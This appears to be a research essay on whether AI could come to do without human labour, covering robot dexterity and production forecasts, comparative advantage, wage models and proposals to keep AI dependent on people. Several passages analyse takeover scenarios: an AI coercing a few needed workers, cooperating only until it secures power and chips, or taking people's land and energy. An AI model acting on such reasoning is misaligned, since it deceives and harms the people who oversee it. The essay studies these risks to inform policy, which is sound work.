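Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is not good enough. If so, progress could be sudden, since a company can copy better software to every suitable robot it has already built, whereas better hands would require new robots or at least new parts.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Picking up a fragile object takes exactly the right amount of force, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Unitree's robots gave a martial arts display on Chinese television in February 2026 that Understanding AI describes as stunning, but the display is little evidence that they could repair a pump.

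The roboticist Rodney Brooks takes a similar view in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, where he argues that the money going into training these robots will not make them dexterous. Clara Collier, the moderator of the Asterisk debate, summarises the reason as a lack of sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels. She also gives the usual reply, that robots may not need to copy human touch. Self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of their cameras, and a robot's hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

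There is some evidence that better training helps even without better hands. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) reports that Toyota's humanoid ELEY learned to fold T-shirts almost perfectly after about 1,500 training attempts over two weeks. Its body was presumably good enough for this task from the start. But a T-shirt is soft and hard to damage, so folding one does not test the fine control of force that Lee has in mind.

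A more direct test is to have a skilled person operate a robot remotely. If the person can do a job this way, the robot mainly needs better AI for that job. If the person fails too, the problem is probably the robot's body or sensors. The result may well differ between jobs, and a self-sufficient AI would need robots that could do every job it could not avoid.

### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades in many conditions and heals small injuries by itself. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying for most jobs.

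Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver meals along pavements. When Lee reported on them six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough, and suspects that reliability, maintenance costs and low profits held them back.

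AgiBot, which had built 20,000 humanoid robots by September 2026, told Global Times that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years were separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Production figures are evidence of progress on the first two but not the third.

The effect of wear depends on how long robots last. If production doubled every year, about half of all the robots ever built would be less than a year old. So if each robot worked for only a year, the fleet would reach any given size about a year later than if robots never wore out. But if robots lasted only a week, keeping 10 million at work would take 520 million new ones a year.

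Repairing robots takes fewer materials than replacing them, but it takes labor. If robots can repair one another, frequent breakdowns only use up some of their working time, but if only people can repair them, AI needs more people as it adds robots. Lee accepts that AI could manage with unreliable robots if it needed only about a thousand, because it could constantly repair or replace them, but he thinks it would need far more.

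### How fast production can grow

Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. Forecasts have recently been too low. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 estimate for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000.

Suppose that manufacturers build 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and that yearly output then grows at a constant rate. Ignoring robots that wear out, the total built would pass 10 million and 100 million in these years:

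| Yearly output multiplies by | 10 million built | 100 million built |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 2 | 2033 | 2036 |
| 3 | 2031 | 2033 |

IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, which implies growth of about 1.8 times a year from the 2026 figure. Doubling every year would produce 100 million robots by 2036, just soon enough for Cotra's forecast. Even Lee allows for numbers like these. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots, but he disputes that anyone has built that prototype.

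Cotra describes their disagreement the same way, saying that if everyone accepted that today's robots were good enough, it would make sense to extend the trend in their production, as analysts do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably once mass production begins, but he does not think anyone can predict when robots will become reliable enough. Waymo's self-driving software handled perhaps 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could tell how long the remaining errors would take to fix. Even now that the cars work, Waymo will need years to build enough of them and get permission to operate in more cities.

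If good robot hands need a new idea, they could take a long time to develop. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. AI might shorten this, but it would still have to build and test the hands.

Growth in earlier products also suggests that yearly doubling would be hard to sustain. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) reports that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years while demand was strong, which is slower than the growth in any row of the table. A small industry can easily triple its output for a year or two, but to make 10 million robots a year it would need far more motors, batteries and factories. The table is therefore better read as what Cotra's forecast requires than as a prediction.

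### What chip workers have not written down

AI Impacts argued that much of the skill in chip production exists only in the people who do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

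Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI might also learn well enough to work out missing details from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

The first reply weakens Lee's example considerably, because his imaginary workers vanish before anyone can learn from them, whereas a company automating a plant could have AI watch its workers for years. Toyota already plans something like this in car manufacturing. Blake reports that Toyota's workers are training ELEY to capture the skills of its master craftsmen. Success at folding T-shirts does not show that such training can capture the craftsmen's skills, let alone those of chip engineers.

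Lee doubts automation would make chip plants much more profitable. He suspects machines already do most of the routine work, and that a company would save some salaries without producing chips much faster. People are there largely because machines break. Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build new plants in the United States. Cotra adds that demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, so anything that allowed faster expansion would be valuable. Lee accepts that more plants would be profitable, but asks whether physical work or unwritten expertise limits how fast they can be built.

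If expertise is the limit, AI could learn it and direct less skilled workers, without any robots. That would help companies build plants sooner, but it would also weaken the incentive to automate the workers' manual labor.

### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. A fixed robot can do most of a factory task if someone brings it a box of parts, and paying for both is usually cheaper than using a humanoid robot that can walk to the shelf. In this future, robots and people make each other more productive, output grows, and AI still needs people.

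The remaining tasks are often irregular. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. Automated scientific laboratories have mostly followed fixed procedures, while people have continued to do the irregular work, according to Nautilus. The company Medra AI is trying to build robots that can adapt to irregular work. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) warns that a robot that succeeds in a demonstration is still far from doing such tasks reliably and repeatedly.

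Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these tasks at about the same time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but a single kind of AI later learned to write essays, answer history questions and program. Training robots on a wide enough range of physical tasks might have a similar effect. General-purpose robots would also solve the problem, raised by Collier, that nobody has much incentive to build a special robot for each obscure component that chip production depends on.

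The comparison is reasonable, but language models could learn from an enormous quantity of existing text. Robots have no comparable record of physical work, and their mistakes can break things. The current effort to collect robot data may yet supply enough. For now, the evidence from factories and laboratories fits Lee's view of rare tasks better than Cotra's.

### Routes around humanoid robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need robots that match people. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned machines to suit them, for example with larger knobs. This would replace a difficult robotics problem with a lot of ordinary construction. The concession matters because Lee's case rests partly on how far robot hands fall short of human ones.

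Cotra also considers a more radical route, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people direct laboratory research and design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. AI could then become self-sufficient before anyone had built millions of humanoid robots. Cotra doesn't think anyone can rule this out with much confidence.

Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers cannot build a machine that both matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A body that repairs itself may need technology very different from steel and plastic. The research would also need many experiments, which people or robots would have to carry out.

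Bacteria show that small, self-copying machines are possible, but not that AI could design useful ones soon. This route is the hardest part of Cotra's forecast to check, because robot production figures might give little warning of it.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought calls a rough research note, examines what could happen as AI takes over physical production. It describes three stages.

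The process starts with AI directing human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked, and AI could also improve how whole factories are organised. Forethought estimates that better individual performance could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Together these would multiply physical output by 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. That is probably optimistic, because the best firms may do well partly thanks to better equipment, which advice alone would not give the others.

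In the next stage, fully autonomous factories replace the workers. Together, these factories make all the parts and machines needed for more factories and robots, so no single robot has to copy itself, and a larger fleet can build the next one faster. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things more quickly than large ones can.

The number of robots of all kinds in the world took six years to double most recently. Forethought uses two calculations to estimate how fast autonomous factories could double it. Each year, US manufacturing produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, they would double in about two years, and better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.

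The other calculation is for a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of a manual labourer earning $40,000 a year. If the robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, it produces $240,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human planning and design could halve that.

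Both results assume that robots can already do everything people do, so they do not show when such robots will exist. The manufacturing calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that would have to expand along with the factories. Forethought gives about one year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix, and the longer figure seems safer.

The difference matters because growth could speed up. Experience in other industries suggests that the number of robots might double one to five times before production became efficient enough to double the growth rate. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. Thirty doublings, which would multiply the number of robots by about a billion, would take about six years. If the first three doublings took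 three years each, all thirty would take about 18 years.

Forethought thinks 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power roughly a billionfold increase. It suggests that the fastest doublings might take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals grow from food that other organisms have already made, whereas robots would have to extract and refine their materials. Forethought also acknowledges that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold back the rest.

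### How few people would be enough?

AI might need only a small group of people long before it could do without anyone. Cotra asks Lee to imagine a thousand unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces and following instructions from an AI that has all the specialised knowledge. Lee thinks AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people completely, but that it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand. He hopes people would refuse to take part.

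Lee and Cotra differ partly because Lee at first pictures people doing most of the physical work, while Cotra means millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the odd jobs that remain. After Cotra explains this, Lee still thinks a few thousand people is far too few, because those jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to be at that mine when its machines need help.

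Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the figure were 20 million, automating 95% of their work would leave work for a million people, and automating 99% would leave work for 200,000. Getting down to a thousand would require automating 99.995%. These figures assume that the remaining work could be combined into full-time jobs. If it were spread over 20,000 sites that each needed one person on duty day and night, and each site took five people to cover the shifts, AI would need 100,000 people, however little each did.

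Remote control could reduce that number. A person in another country could help a robot that couldn't work out how to do a job, but not one whose hands were too clumsy for it. Whether robots are limited mainly by intelligence or by dexterity therefore affects how many people AI would need, as well as when it could do without them.

Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI would need, because a takeover becomes easier as that number falls. If AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers.

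### What would change their minds

Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next two or three years. She wants measurements of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are building. She also wants to know whether a good robot hand is impossible to build now or just unprofitable, for example, whether engineers could build one for $100 million. She would learn little from any of this about the route through tiny machines.

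Lee would move his forecast earlier if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they were not very good, and if they became cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects. The 2026 shipments are only weak evidence for an earlier date so far, because most of the robots entertain visitors or collect data, and shipment counts do not measure how long a robot works before it breaks.

Cotra and Lee would interpret growth in specialised robots differently. Cotra would see any machines that took over more of the work of producing AI as a sign of progress, whatever their shape. Lee thinks rapid progress in robotics with few humanoid robots would suggest that people still had an essential role. If humanoid robots instead directly replaced a growing share of workers, he could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

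Cotra's preferred measure is a detailed map of the work behind AI, from mines to data centres, showing which tasks people do and how many people AI could lose without being affected. If her forecast is right, machines should take over more of those tasks within the next few years. An earlier sign may be the spread of humanoid robots in ordinary industry. Infox.ru reports that Counterpoint expects them to spread more noticeably among logistics companies, electronics manufacturers and carmakers in the first half of 2027.

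## Whether an AI that could do without people would stop dealing with them

An AI that no longer needed people could stop dealing with them, but it might gain by continuing. It could benefit from having people repair its machines even if its own robots were better at the work, just as a plant can benefit from a fungus it could live without.

### Trading with a partner that is worse at everything

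The main reason to expect trade to continue is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose that in an hour an AI's robot can do 10 repairs or 100 inspections, while a person can do 3 repairs or 3 inspections. The robot is better at both jobs, but each repair takes time in which it could have done 10 inspections. If the person does three repairs for the AI, the robot saves 18 minutes, enough for 30 more inspections. The AI could give the person the value of 10 inspections and both would gain, since the person could have done only 3 in that hour.

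*AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. It compares AGI to highly skilled workers, who cannot teach at a university while working on an assembly line. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives an example from radiology, where the computing power needed for one difficult judgement could instead be used to read thousands of other scans.

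The argument depends on robots being too busy to do everything. If the AI can easily add robots, a person's work is worth only the robot time it saves. If a robot-hour costs 0.5 and yields 10 repairs, nobody would pay more than 0.05 for a repair, so a person who does 3 an hour earns at most 0.15 an hour, or 1.5 in ten hours. If a day's food costs 2, the person cannot live on these earnings, even though both sides can still gain from the trade.

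| Situation | Cost of a robot-hour | Most a person can earn in a day | A day's food | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Robots are scarce | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Robots get cheaper | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | −1.25 |
| Robots also make food cheaper | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Data centres and solar farms bid for farmland | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |

Cheaper robots therefore harm this worker only if food does not become cheaper too. Robots could reduce the labour that goes into food, but they could not make more land, and they might compete for it. The effect also depends on what a person owns. In the starting case, someone who received 0.5 a day from rent or shares could get by, and a landowner would gain from the bidding that made food expensive.

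Comparative advantage explains why both sides can benefit from trade but, as Econlib notes, not how they will divide the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law keeps wages high enough to live on, so people might need another source of income. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that if robots cost a twentieth as much as workers, any company that kept its workers would go out of business. That would be true if the workers insisted on their old wages. They might keep their jobs by accepting a twentieth as much, but few could live on that pay, just as horses' work came to be worth less than their feed.

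In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that this could happen to people in general. He acknowledges that most economists are more optimistic, because average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* adds that people seem to have found new tasks faster than machines took over the old ones. But those machines each did only a few things, so this record is weaker evidence about general-purpose robots, which could learn the new tasks too.

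People may stay cheaper than robots for some physical work. A robot in a tropical rainforest needs cooling, a sealed casing, regular maintenance and a power supply that survives storms, whereas a person can live on food grown nearby. In the example, a person could live on repair work wherever a robot-hour cost more than about 0.67. The number of such places left would depend on engineering that nobody has done yet, and they could employ only some of the world's people.

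### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, answers that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops and looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

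On this view, people and ants don't trade because they can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what to clean, or promise them honey for leaving a kitchen. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Grace concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, but not permanently.

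Communication can't be the whole explanation, because plants exchange services with fungi, and people with their gut bacteria, without any shared language. But these partnerships took a very long time to evolve. Communication lets partners set up an exchange quickly, which is the strongest part of Grace's argument.

An AI could also coerce people, because people understand threats. Ants don't, so people can kill them but can't force them to clean a pipe. Some readers of the essay replied that an AI with overwhelming force could make people work by closing off every other way of living. Biological market theory also leaves out this possibility.

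### Wages when computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. In the model, people and computers can both do any type of work, and the amount done is

L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. For physical work, Q also includes the energy that machines use. The model assumes that α is finite for every job and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

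Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, such as producing energy and food or maintaining infrastructure. The rest is "supplementary" and might include hospitality, literature and academic economics. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

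This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that AI should leave some essential work to people. If AI left all repairs to people, the economy would produce more of everything else as computing power grew, but the number of repairs would stay the same. Each additional repair would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers for repairs too. From then on, the cost of doing repairs by computer would limit what people could earn from them, just as the cost of a robot-hour did in the earlier example.

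A worker in this economy earns at most the price of the computing power needed to replace them in the task where they are hardest to replace. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising as the economy grows. If everyone's work is worth 100 units of computing power and the economy has another 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, although their pay buys as much as before. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, compared with 10^15 to 10^18 for a human brain. Eight billion people would then receive less than one part in 10^26 of total income.

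Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what people produced before. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, that economy would be using its workers inefficiently, which competitive markets are supposed to prevent. The theorem concerns total wages, so some groups could still earn less than before.

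Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if land, energy and materials are scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for them. That is how the worker in the earlier example could be unable to afford food. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and people own these resources. Even if wages fell, people's total income from wages and resources would still rise. This protects people as a group only as long as they remain the owners, and it does little for those who own nothing.

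Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about scarcity. In one of their scenarios, a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals holds back growth, and eventually the economy stagnates and wages collapse.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, also doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo's theorem compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the tasks that required the most expertise. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies could become so powerful that workers are no longer paid what their work is worth. The objection is serious because Restrepo's result relies on competitive markets to set wages.

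They also think the change could be slow. In a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, people would remain the cheaper option for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Restrepo's own analysis suggests that wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If the delay is in working out how to automate each task, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with the worker's skill could do.

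### Two reasons people might still be needed

Some tasks that are easy for people, such as gripping and balancing, are harder for machines than mathematics, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this to Restrepo's model, with an example in which physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as mental work and computing power grows by 22% a year. In this example, computers take over mental work around year 12, and workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50%. It stays near that level until computers can also do the physical work, around year 92, and then falls to zero.

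The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, the same calculation would give about 3 and 27 years. The example also has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a larger workforce would take longer to replace. Bara shows that workers could keep their share permanently if machines could never do some essential physical task. But human bodies already do all these tasks, so it is hard to see why no machine ever could.

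*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead identifies the limit as checking AI's work. If companies use more AI agents than people can supervise, some of the agents' output will look valuable but won't be, and the economy will lose resources to it. The need for checking would keep people in work for as long as AI could not do it reliably. But it is mainly the people using AI who need the checks, to know that it has done what they asked. An AI pursuing its own goals would not need them to approve its results.

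### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers also supply money. They save part of their wages, and banks and pension funds invest some of those savings in machines that replace workers. If automation cut wages too quickly, it could therefore run short of funds.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine when this dependence ends. They model AI as "artificial labour", which does a person's work but can be owned and accumulated by investors like a machine. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of machines and artificial labour are enough to pay for further automation.

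Suppose workers save 10% of their income and the owners of machines and AI save 30%. Workers earn 60 and owners earn 40, so workers save 6 and owners save 12. If continued automation requires 15 in savings, at least 3 must come from workers. Some years later, workers earn 50, owners earn 60 and automation requires 17. The owners now save 18, which is enough without the workers. Breakaway has happened even though workers still earn almost half of all income.

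Further automation can make breakaway more secure even if it reduces total output, as long as it moves enough income to owners who save more of it. More artificial labour may raise or lower workers' total income, depending on how easily it can replace them. Even if that total falls because there are fewer jobs, average pay in the remaining jobs can rise.

The model also predicts that investors may begin to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them, because they expect wages to fall and changing how they raise money takes time and effort. The plant in the break-even example had no such foresight, and selection favoured keeping the fungus until it became a net loss. A partner that can plan ahead may begin to leave sooner than market theory suggests.

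Automation could still need people's work after breakaway. Edhan and Hellman treat breakaway and the need for people's work as separate questions, and their investors could well be human. But breakaway would remove one reason for owners to care whether workers prosper.

### Leaving without a rebellion

People could lose their place in the economy without any AI deciding to abandon them. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies could stop investing in people while keeping full control of their AI. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies offer good salaries because they need skilled staff. If AI did the work, neither would get a return from spending on people.

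Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil does not need educated taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

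Oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, and most people were extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two countries, think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

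Norway is the best counterexample. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil income, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. One study found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Drago and Laine take this as evidence that democracy is probably necessary to escape the resource curse, and warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway. The study is more encouraging than they allow, since it suggests that a reasonably strong democracy may be enough. But those democracies still depended on their citizens' work, so the study doesn't show whether democracy would protect people whose work was no longer needed.

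In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process in which even those in charge could lose control. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human labour and thought. AI would remove the second reason and could then weaken the first. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace workers and decision-makers, fill culture with its own material and run an efficient state in which citizens have no real part. Institutions might then drift away from human interests without anyone planning it, much as the fenced acacias came to feed their ants less.

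Jedlička objects that this account treats people as onlookers, when workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so a single worldwide outcome is less likely than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests.

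Resistance seems likely, but it may not succeed. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had only short-lived effects, and Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. People would therefore have more influence early on, when the danger would be harder to see.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could deal with the problems as they emerged, and that handing decisions to AI might be good for them if the AI shared their goals, since human decision-makers are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and his co-authors have replied in discussion that a government's AI may serve the institution instead of the people nominally in charge of it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. The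 example has a weakness, because kings noticed that they were losing power. One was executed after a civil war with Parliament, and later kings gave up power partly because they feared the same fate.

Unlike horses, people can own property, which could still give them an income if nobody needed their work. Retired people already live this way, and younger people, who are stronger and more numerous, do not rob them. But retired people can vote, and their younger neighbours expect to grow old themselves. An AI would have no such reason to uphold property rights. Losing property would also do more harm than it does now, because a person who could not earn a living would have no way to recover.

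### Exchange, neglect and removal

If people did lose their place in the economy, their fate would depend on whether they kept the means to support themselves. Exchange could continue, for example in work where it matters that a human does it or where robots remain expensive. That work might pay well or barely keep people alive. Continued exchange would not guarantee safety, since European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans and still took most of their land.

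Neglect means that AI, or the people who own it, would stop dealing with everyone else and leave them alone. People lived without AI until very recently, so they are not obligate partners. With enough land, energy and tools, they could in principle go on producing for one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AI. But they might no longer have these things, or the skills to use them. A society that had let AI run its farms and hospitals for fifty years might have forgotten how to run them itself, much as a species can lose the genes for a function its partner performs. The neglect that Drago and Laine describe is harsher, because those who stopped investing in people would also control most of the resources.

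AI would remove people if they were in the way. It needs land, energy and materials, and people use all three. People have driven many rainforest species to extinction without hostility, by clearing land for other uses. Optimists point out that people ignore or avoid most other species, and that an AI powerful enough to destroy people could also find its resources elsewhere. Fighting uses up resources too, and even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage. These reasons to think removal is not inevitable become weaker as AI expands, since an industry that covered much of the Earth with solar panels would leave little room for farms.

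Comparative advantage doesn't protect people here, because it covers only the choice between trading with them and leaving them alone, not the option of taking what they have. In the starting case of the robot example, a day of a person's repairs is worth at most 1.5 to the AI. If the land and energy used to produce the person's food could instead produce something worth 2, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Whether it took them would depend on what it wanted and on whether anyone could still enforce the person's right to keep them.

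## Whether people could keep AI dependent on them

An AI that had no substitute for people's work would have to keep dealing with them, whatever its goals. People might therefore be safer if they prevented it from ever getting a substitute. An AM fungus cannot stop a plant from evolving cluster roots, but people build the robots that could replace them and could in principle decide which ones to build.

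People don't make that decision together, though. The companies that make and buy robots get the profit, while everyone shares the loss of bargaining power. A company that refused to build them would lose its customers and barely reduce the danger, because its rivals would build them instead.

AI can also plan. Some plant lineages lost their fungi before they had a replacement, whereas an AI that understood its own needs would secure power, chips and repairs before it stopped cooperating with people. Dependence would therefore restrain a planning AI more reliably than it restrains a plant, which can lose a partner by chance. But the AI could cooperate fully until it had all of these, so its earlier good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards.

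People, unlike fungi, could watch for this and respond. Counting the people AI still needs, as Cotra suggests, would help. But Planned Obsolescence predicts a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the AI industry and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. Governments that waited for proof would probably act too late, so they would have to start while AI clearly needed people, when the danger would still seem remote.

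### Limiting robots or reserving work

One way to keep AI dependent on people is to limit the number of robots. Suppose AI needs work done that would take 20 million people, and a treaty allows 5 million robots. If each robot works three times as many hours as a person and is otherwise no better, the robots do the work of 15 million people, and AI still needs 5 million people. If the next model is also twice as fast, the same number of robots could do the work of 30 million people, and AI would no longer need human workers. Governments would have to lower the limit as robots improved, or also limit what robots can do.

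Governments could instead reserve certain jobs for people, such as repairing power lines or running chip plants. This protects people only if AI would run out of what those jobs provide before it learned to do them. An AI that lost its chip workers could run on its existing chips for several years while it learned their jobs. Several years might not be enough if Lee is right about how hard the plants would be to restart, but a very capable AI might learn faster. Power lines would fail much sooner, but repairing them is easier to learn, and a data centre with its own solar panels would need them less. It is hard to find a job that AI would need done soon but would take a long time to replace. Reserving several jobs would be safer, because AI would have to replace them all.

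Partial dependence may also be too weak to protect people. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, selection stops favouring AI that helps people once AI can repair itself a fifth as well as people can repair it.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Few proposals from these years are meant to keep AI dependent on people, and no government appears to have adopted a rule for that purpose. Some proposals made for other reasons could have a similar effect.

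In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if attackers or a hostile AI took control of millions of robots. They recommend designing each robot for a particular job and leaving out any sensors, limbs or computing power the job doesn't require. Their examples of possible rules include keeping AGI out of the software that controls robots, and limiting robots' speed, range of motion and strength.

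Such rules might preserve some work for people. Lee expects specialised machines to leave the last 1–5% of many jobs to people, and a rule that favoured those machines could keep it that way. But specialised machines, which Vermeer and colleagues would regulate least, could still take over most of the work that AI needs. Software limits might not last. The paper warns that a single software update could put millions of robots under an attacker's control. An update could also turn a restricted robot into a general-purpose one if its body were good enough, though a robot without hands would be much harder to convert.

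The physicist Anthony Aguirre would restrict the AI itself. His 2023 essay *Close the Gates* proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and predicts that systems within those limits could provide nearly all the benefits people want. The later *Keep The Future Human* calls for AI that works as a tool, with people "deeply and centrally involved" in what it does. Such an AI would need people's decisions only because a rule required them. Breaking the rule would not cut off its electricity or chips, so the rule would protect people only while the AI followed it or people could enforce it.

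Even a plan to slow AI down may not preserve the need for human labour. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an international treaty that would slow the AI race while research on controlling AI continued. Under this plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People's safety would then depend on whether the research on controlling AI had succeeded, because AI would need little of their work.

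### Why companies and governments would automate anyway

Each step towards ending AI's dependence on people saves somebody money or lets them build more. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson want more research on robot safety, but they also present it as a benefit that robots could remove the limits human labour places on what people can build.

Two further points support Cotra's forecast that the AI industry would automate within about two years of AI being able to do the work. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of production itself. Earlier AI systems would also have automated much of the industry by then, making their successors easier to install. The forecast assumes that governments continue to regulate the industry lightly. Governments could regulate it more strictly, and if Lee is right about robots, they have decades to decide whether to do so.

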